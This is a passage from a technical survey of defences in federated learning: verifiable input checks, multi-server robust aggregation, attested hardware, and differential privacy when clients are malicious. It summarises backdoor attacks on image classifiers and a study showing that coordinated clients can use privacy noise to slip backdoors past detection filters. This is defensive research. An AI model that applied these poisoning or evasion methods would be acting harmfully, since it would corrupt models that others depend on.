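With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, EIFFeL trained a digit classifier to the accuracy it would have reached without an attack, taking 2.4 seconds per round. By default, EIFFeL's speed tests used updates with only 1,000 entries. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the update and with the square of the number of clients, so training large models would be far slower.

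### Harmful updates with valid proofs

A valid proof shows that an update obeys the rule, and a harmful update may obey it too. Lycklama and colleagues tested a rule under which the server limited each update to 1.5 times the median length. One malicious client took part in every round, among 30 clients for digits and 40 for CIFAR-10. The attacker tried to make the model read ordinary 7s as 1s or classify green cars as birds, and its success rate stayed below 10% throughout.

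For rare inputs, however, few honest clients, if any, had examples that would counteract the attack. The attacker also tried to make the model classify European-style 7s as 1s and Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. The first backdoor reached 50% success after about 75 rounds, and the second after about 500. The model memorised false labels for images of random noise in fewer than 100 rounds.

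The attacker could sometimes succeed without a crafted update, by following the training program on mislabelled data. This achieved at least half the crafted attack's success rate on rare inputs and about the same rate on random noise. Lycklama and colleagues consider such persistent attacks unlikely among phones, because an attacker would need to control more than 1% of all clients to be selected often enough, but this argument does not apply to a small consortium.

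A stricter rule for accepting inputs does not necessarily give more protection. In *Efficient Byzantine-Robust and Provably Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the server trains a reference model on clean data, and each client proves that its own model is close to the reference model and points in a similar direction. But the direction condition can add little to the distance condition. If the distance is at most a tenth of the reference model's length, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, is at least about 0.995.

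Strict rules can also exclude honest clients. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that every honest update passes the test, and say that a client whose update fails has no incentive to take part. A hospital with unusual patients could shrink its update to meet a length limit, but it could not pass a similarity test without misrepresenting what it had learned.

### Using several servers

*PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) applies rules that compare clients, including Krum and the trimmed mean, to encrypted updates. Two or more servers each hold part of the decryption key, and all must take part in decryption. The servers multiply the encrypted updates by a random number hidden from all of them, then calculate on the results. If two squared distances are 4 and 9 and the random number is 7, the servers obtain 196 and 441, because each squared distance is multiplied by 7². The smaller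 distance is still smaller, and Krum needs only that comparison.

The scheme assumes that at least one server is honest. That server checks the others' calculations and withholds its part of the key if it finds an error. The scheme relies on the chosen robust rule to handle a malicious client's update, so it has that rule's usual limits. A malicious server should be unable to corrupt the result, but it can stop training by refusing to help decrypt.

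Lycklama and colleagues report that companies have struggled to set up servers that reliably do not collude, even when an outside non-profit runs one of them. Non-collusion is a more natural assumption for a few hospitals that each run a server, because each honest hospital can trust its own.

For a model with 818,000 parameters, Kasyap and colleagues report a computing time of 1.1 seconds, compared with 18 seconds for ELSA, an earlier system that uses two servers to enforce a size limit, and 4,742 seconds for RoFL. The RoFL figure equals the estimate for its slowest version in the table above, minus the time for secure aggregation alone. RoFL's version with random checks adds only 233 seconds. With 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, Krum required 13 gigabytes of communication, compared with 5 megabytes for a size limit.

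A more serious problem with the protocol as described is that a malicious client could recover every honest client's update, which would defeat the purpose of encrypting them. Every client publishes $g^u$ for each parameter $u$ of its update so that the servers can check each other, but without the random factor that RoFL includes. Kasyap and colleagues argue that nobody can work backwards to $u$, which is true for large random numbers. But a parameter rounded to 32 bits has only about four billion possible values. RoFL's server routinely searches a range of that size to read its sum, and a malicious client could do the same. Adding a random factor would hide the parameters, but the servers' checks would also have to change.

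### Attested hardware and what is in use

A client could train inside a trusted execution environment, like those on Google's keyboard servers, and prove which program produced its update rather than prove something about the update's values. The hardware signs a statement identifying the program, a process called attestation, so the server could accept only updates from the agreed training program. This would rule out crafted updates, including those within a size limit, without a separate proof for each parameter.

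Attestation does not verify that the training data are genuine, so attacks that need only mislabelled data would still work. It also requires everyone to trust the hardware manufacturer, and a malicious client has physical access to the machine and can try to break the protection. If the hardware also kept the global model secret, privacy would improve because the client could not copy successive versions and subtract its own update. However, the client could then use the model only through the protected program.

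Basic secure aggregation is the most established of these methods. CommIT's *References & Further Reading*, a reading list from a Berlin research group, calls the 2017 protocol the production standard for privacy in federated learning but names no deployments. RoFL, EIFFeL and PRoVeFL are research prototypes that their designers tested on a few rented machines or a single large computer. Google's newer keyboard system uses attested hardware on its servers, not on the phones.

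## Differential privacy when other participants are dishonest

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but clients still receive a global model that depends on everyone's data. Differential privacy limits what they can learn from that model. Whether the limit holds when some clients cheat depends mainly on who adds the noise: the server, each client for itself, or all the clients together.

### An honest server adds the noise

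McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, added user-level privacy to federated averaging. For clients with equal weight, the server computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\sum_i \text{clip}(\Delta_i) + N\Big),$$

where clipping limits each update to length $S$, and $m$ is the expected number of clients in a round. $N$ is random noise with a standard deviation of $zS$ in each parameter.

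Suppose malicious clients want to know whether the server used Alice's data. Let $A$ be the sum of everyone else's updates. The noise has to hide the difference between $A$ and $A$ plus Alice's update, which is at most $S$ whatever $A$ is. If $S = 1$ and $A = 5$, the attackers must tell 5 from at most 6. If they push $A$ up to 500, they must tell 500 from at most 501, which is no easier. They can subtract their own updates, but this shifts both totals by the same amount.

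Malicious clients can also study each new model before they choose their next update. The guarantee still holds, because each round's limit applies for every starting model and every $A$, so the server can add up the privacy loss across rounds as usual. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defines the limit to hold for every strategy of the malicious clients, including colluding and reacting to what the server publishes.

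In the 2017 pseudocode, each client clips its own update, and a malicious client would skip this step. If the server always divides by the same $m$, an oversized update ruins the model but doesn't reveal whether Alice took part. If the server divides by the number of clients that actually took part, the oversized update can reveal this. Suppose 99 other clients take part and one of them sends 1,000,000. The average is about 10,101 without Alice and about 10,000 with her, and noise designed for updates of length 1 cannot hide a difference of 101. The server should therefore clip every update itself.

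With many users, this arrangement reduces accuracy only slightly. McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word predictor on data from 763,430 users, with about 5,000 per round, and reached an $\varepsilon$ of 4.6 with $\delta = 10^{-9}$. The model's accuracy was 17.5%, the same as without differential privacy. Training took about 60 times as much computation, mostly because the version without differential privacy needed only 100 users per round. They calculated that the same training on 100 million users would lower $\varepsilon$ to 1.2.

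Five hospitals cannot get the same result. In the test, the longest permitted update was 15 and $z$ was about 1, so the noise in each parameter of the average was 15/5,000 = 0.003. With five clients it would be 15/5 = 3, a thousand times as much. The large federation also benefits from selecting users at random, because an attacker can't be sure that Alice took part in a given round. If all five hospitals join every round, standard accounting gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 700 after 1,000 rounds, even with the larger noise. This is why user-level privacy made training fail in the small groups that Melis and colleagues tested.

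### Each client adds enough noise for itself

A client that distrusts the server can add noise to its updates before sending them. If this noise is enough to protect the client's data by itself, the client needs to trust only its own software. Other participants can subtract their own updates from the total, collude or send false updates, but they can't weaken the privacy guarantee because they are only processing a message that is already private.

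If each of these $n$ clients adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total noise has standard deviation $\sqrt{n}\,\sigma$, whereas an honest server would need to add only $\sigma$. With 10,000 clients, the sum is 100 times as noisy. In *SoK: Enhancing Cryptographic Collaborative Learning with Differential Privacy*, a survey of systems that combine the two techniques, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) cite an example from Google in which a system that collected usage statistics with this kind of noise failed to detect a signal shared by a million users, despite billions of reports.

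Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, compared two ways of adding noise on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. When clients added noise to their updates in every round, the final model had a test loss of 2.37. When the clients trained on encrypted updates and noise was added only before the model was released, the loss was 1.09. Much of this gain comes from adding noise once instead of in every round, which is safe only if nobody can read the intermediate models. They also report a lower $\varepsilon$ for the encrypted version, 4.3 compared with 7.3, but they estimated both values from the success of an attack. Neither value is a guarantee, because a better attack could show a larger leak.

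Some designs try to preserve accuracy by adding less noise where it seems unnecessary. Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, add noise only to the layers of a client's model whose parameters are large enough to matter for accuracy. They report better accuracy and prove a record-level guarantee. But in the algorithm as written, a client uploads the remaining layers without noise. Those layers also come from training on private data, so a formal guarantee can't cover them, and a curious client may still learn something from them through the global model.

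### Clients share the noise

Clients can avoid most of the extra noise by dividing the required noise among themselves. If the sum needs noise with variance $\sigma^2$, each of $n$ clients adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/n$ and sends its update through secure aggregation. The sum then contains the same amount of noise as an honest server would have added. No client's own noise is enough to protect it, so each depends on the others to add their shares.

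A malicious client can leave out its share of the noise. The noise variance is then only $(n-1)/n$ of what the guarantee assumes, which weakens the protection against everyone who receives the model. An honest-but-curious client can weaken the protection against itself by the same amount without breaking any rule. As Heikkilä (2024) points out in *On Using Secure Aggregation in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, it can add its noise as instructed, remember the values and subtract them from the result.

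One missing share lowers the standard deviation of the noise by about 5% with ten clients, because $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$, and by about 29% with two. For a single release with the usual formula for Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon$ is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so a planned $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 becomes 0.53 with ten clients and 0.71 with two. A lone attacker cannot reduce the noise further, because any number it picks without knowing the honest clients' noise leaves that noise in place.

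The standard remedy is to plan for the missing shares. If up to $t$ clients may be dishonest, each client adds noise with variance $\sigma^2/(n-t)$, so the honest clients' noise is sufficient by itself. When everybody turns out to be honest, the model contains more noise than it needs:

| Clients | Dishonest clients | Standard deviation left without the remedy | Extra standard deviation if all are honest |
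|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.95% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 5 | 71% | 41% |
| 10 | 9 | 32% | 216% |
| 5 | 1 | 89% | 12% |
| 2 | 1 | 71% | 41% |

Guarding against one dishonest client therefore takes little extra noise, except in very small groups. A client that trusts nobody must assume that all $n-1$ others are dishonest and add the full noise itself, which removes the advantage of sharing the noise.

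Another remedy is to generate the noise so that no participant knows it. According to Capano and colleagues, several servers can do this jointly using cryptographic protocols, so a client has no share of the noise to omit or subtract. The protocols are slower, and the servers must not collude. Most of the 22 systems in the survey instead assume that everyone follows the protocol and nobody colludes.

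### Missing clients and secret pairs

Honest clients cause the same problem when they lose their connection, because the noise they would have added is missing. Jiang, Wang and Chen (2022), in *Taming Client Dropout and Improving Efficiency for Distributed Differential Privacy*, simulated this with records of when real phones were available. The server drew 16 of 100 clients per round, and the planned $\varepsilon$ was 6. The missing noise raised it to 8.6 over 150 rounds on CIFAR-10 and to 7.9 over 300 rounds on CIFAR-100.

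The operator could add extra noise in advance, as Kairouz, Avent and colleagues suggest in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, but it is hard to know how much. In the simulations, planning for half the clients to drop out worked almost perfectly on CIFAR-10 but noticeably reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100. Jiang and colleagues instead have each client add too much noise, in several separate pieces. Once the server knows how many clients remain, those clients send it the short random seeds of the unneeded pieces, and the server subtracts these pieces from the sum.

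This method adapts to clients that visibly drop out, but if a client stays connected and leaves out its noise, secure aggregation hides the omission. The operator still has to plan extra noise to make up for such clients.

*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) combines shared noise with a check on individual updates. Every pair of clients shares a secret seed and uses it to add noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a smaller amount of noise that does not cancel. The server sees every noisy update separately and can filter out suspicious ones before averaging the rest.

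A malicious client can reveal its seeds to the server, but it doesn't have the seeds that honest clients share with each other, so their updates stay hidden. If the malicious client omits its half of the paired noise, its partner's half doesn't cancel and adds noise to the model. The model's accuracy lies between what clients get when each protects itself alone and what an honest server could achieve. The filter is a drawback for large models because, according to Xiang and colleagues, its running time can grow with the cube of the number of parameters.

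### One record, one client and a whole population

A guarantee also needs the right unit. Record-level limits add up over a client's records, a property called group privacy. For a hospital with 500 scans, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per scan becomes $500 \times 0.1 = 50$, which rules out practically nothing. The other parameter grows as well. For a group of $k$ records,

$$\delta_k = k\, e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\, \delta ,$$

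and with these numbers $\delta$ would have to be below $10^{-24}$ for the group's guarantee to mean anything at all.

These are upper limits, and the real leak may be far smaller. But a hospital cannot cite the small $\varepsilon$ as evidence that the model hides what its scans have in common. The 2017 GAN attack exploited this gap. McMahan and colleagues decided against deriving user-level privacy from record-level privacy for the same reason. A phone user may type thousands of words, and the burden of protecting them all as a group would be "prohibitive".

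Heikkilä notes that the clients in a small federation are often hospitals or banks, and that the people who need protection are the patients or customers in their files. The natural unit to protect is then not always the whole client but everything a hospital holds about one patient. This hides whether Alice was a patient, but not that the hospital is the only one in the group that treats her disease. If each hospital's guarantee covers only its own files, a patient with files at two hospitals has a combined guarantee with roughly twice the $\varepsilon$.

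Finer privacy units also make it harder to combine shared noise with federated averaging. One record can affect every local training step, so under a simple analysis, ten steps require ten times the noise. Heikkilä shows that clients can count the privacy loss step by step and still benefit from each other's noise. With a fixed number of rounds, this let clients take more local steps, which improved accuracy by about 16 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and about 4 on two other datasets. His main proof assumes that all clients are honest, so clients need to add the extra noise described above if some are curious or malicious.

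Even user-level privacy does not hide facts about a population. The guarantee for Alice allows a keyboard model to learn that many people have started using a new word, because it would have learned this without her data. The model is meant to learn patterns that many users share, but some shared patterns are sensitive. A malicious client could learn from a medical model that a disease is common in the region where all the hospitals are. It could also learn a secret that many users typed. If 20 colleagues all type the same door code, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per user weakens to an $\varepsilon$ of 20 for the code.

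*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports an $\varepsilon$ of up to 13.69 for Google's keyboard language models, which covers everything one device contributes. Somebody who types on both a phone and a tablet would count as two devices, so their $\varepsilon$ would be about 27 at the upper end. Apple also uses differential privacy with secure aggregation, to learn which scenes iPhone users often photograph. Research systems usually protect a smaller unit, and only 27% of those in the survey by Capano and colleagues offer user-level privacy. A low $\varepsilon$ in a research paper may therefore mean less protection for a client than a higher one in a deployed system.

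### When noise limits the attacker

If an honest server clips every update and adds user-level noise, differential privacy also limits how much a malicious client can influence the model. The definition compares training with and without any one client, and that client may be the attacker. Suppose the model would have a 1% chance of misreading a road sign without the attacker. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the attacker can raise this to at most 2.7%, plus the tiny $\delta$. At an $\varepsilon$ of 4.6, the limit is almost 100%, which gives practically no protection. Record-level privacy doesn't limit the attacker's influence in this way, because the attacker controls a whole client's update.

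For more protection, a server can replace the average with a robust rule such as the median, but it then has to recalculate the noise. Suppose two clients send 0, two send 1, and Alice is the fifth. If she sends 0, the median is 0, and if she sends 1, it is 1. Her choice moves the median by 1 but would move the average by only 0.2. Malicious clients can create such a situation, so the noise for a median must be large enough to hide a change of this size even when thousands of clients take part.

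A trimmed mean is less sensitive because it still averages many values. With 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious, it needs about 2.2 times as much noise as a plain average, according to Xiang and colleagues' formula. They tested this case on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with four kinds of attack, giving each client images from only two classes. The robust rules they tried in their system included the median and a related rule, but only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached a useful accuracy under user-level privacy.

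They also proved a lower limit on the error of any algorithm that combines user-level privacy with robustness. Up to constant factors, the squared length of the gradient at the final model, which would be zero at a perfect solution, is at least

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \Big(1 + \frac{f}{n}\Big)\frac{d\,G^2 \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2} .$$

Here $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, $d$ is the number of parameters and $G$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. The first term is due to robustness and the second to privacy. One attacker among ten raises the second term by only about a third, so robustness and privacy hardly conflict when the server is honest. But neither term shrinks when clients hold more records, so a consortium of five would need more members, not more scans, to achieve user-level privacy.

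### When noise hides the attacker

The conflict is sharper if the server is curious and clients add noise before sending their updates. A robust rule is designed to detect updates that lie far from the rest, and noise pushes the honest updates apart. If each parameter receives noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise in an update with $d$ parameters has a length of about $s\sqrt{d}$. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, this is about 5,000 times $s$, while clipping limits the length of the useful part of the update. A malicious update can easily fall within the resulting spread.

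Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, turned this into a condition. Known proofs for robust rules require that

$$\frac{\sqrt{V + 8d\,C^2\log(1.25/\delta)\,/\,(\varepsilon b)^2}}{\lVert g \rVert} \;\le\; k .$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary variation among honest gradients, $C$ the maximum length of a gradient, $b$ the number of records in a client's batch and $g$ the true gradient. The limit $k$ depends on the rule and on the share of malicious clients. The second term under the root comes from the privacy noise and grows with the number of parameters $d$. To compensate, clients must increase their batch sizes in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, or the share of malicious clients must shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$.

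They say ResNet-50 needs a batch of more than 5,000 records. For a rule that averages the most tightly clustered updates, their inequality gives a batch of about 17,000 records when one client in ten is malicious and each step has $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$. Few hospitals have that many scans of a rare disease.

Another experiment used a tiny model with 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites, and five of the 11 clients were malicious. With batches of 50 records, the model withstood either the noise or the attack alone, but the two together noticeably harmed it. With batches of 500, it withstood both together. Differential privacy and resistance to malicious clients can therefore be combined, but doing so requires larger batches. A single attacker would presumably do less harm than five.

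The condition is also stricter than it needs to be. A rule that meets it is robust, but a rule that fails it may be robust as well. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, a paper by partly the same researchers, made this objection and worked out the unavoidable error directly. If each client holds $m$ records and protects each of them from the server and the other clients, the error is at least in the order of

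$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term in the brackets is the cost of privacy without any attacker. The last is the cost of robustness without privacy. The middle term is the extra cost of wanting both.

The ratio of the middle term to the first is $f/d$, so with one attacker and a million parameters, the middle term is a millionth of the first, which privacy adds even without attackers. If every client has ten times as many records, the first two terms shrink to a hundredth of their size, but the last stays the same. These results are much more encouraging than those of 2021, but they depend on the server using a suitable rule. With the median, the known guarantee for the middle term is worse by a factor of $d$, which makes that term as large as the first even with a single attacker.

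Allouah and colleagues reach the lower error with a rule that compares every possible group of $n - f$ clients and averages the updates from the group whose updates vary least in any direction. With one attacker among ten clients there are ten groups, but the number grows exponentially with the number of attackers. The proofs assume gradients of bounded length, and those for the matching limits also assume simple, bowl-shaped losses. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) presents an algorithm that does not need the assumption about gradient length.

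In *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026), Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues added a qualification about generalisation error, the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Adding more noise for privacy widens this gap when clients add little noise, but narrows it when they already add a lot, so in that case privacy and robustness do not conflict. A small gap does not guarantee a useful model, however, because a model that has learned nothing performs equally badly on both kinds of data.

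The practical danger is that the server's filter no longer detects a backdoor. Earlier studies suggested that privacy noise weakens backdoors, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that it does when malicious clients add the noise as instructed. But they also found that the noise hides the statistical signs that six existing defences use to detect harmful updates. Malicious clients that coordinate can use this to avoid detection while keeping the backdoor strong. The attack needs at least two such clients, so the paper doesn't show what one could do alone. Every countermeasure tested in the paper reduced either the model's accuracy or the honest clients' privacy.
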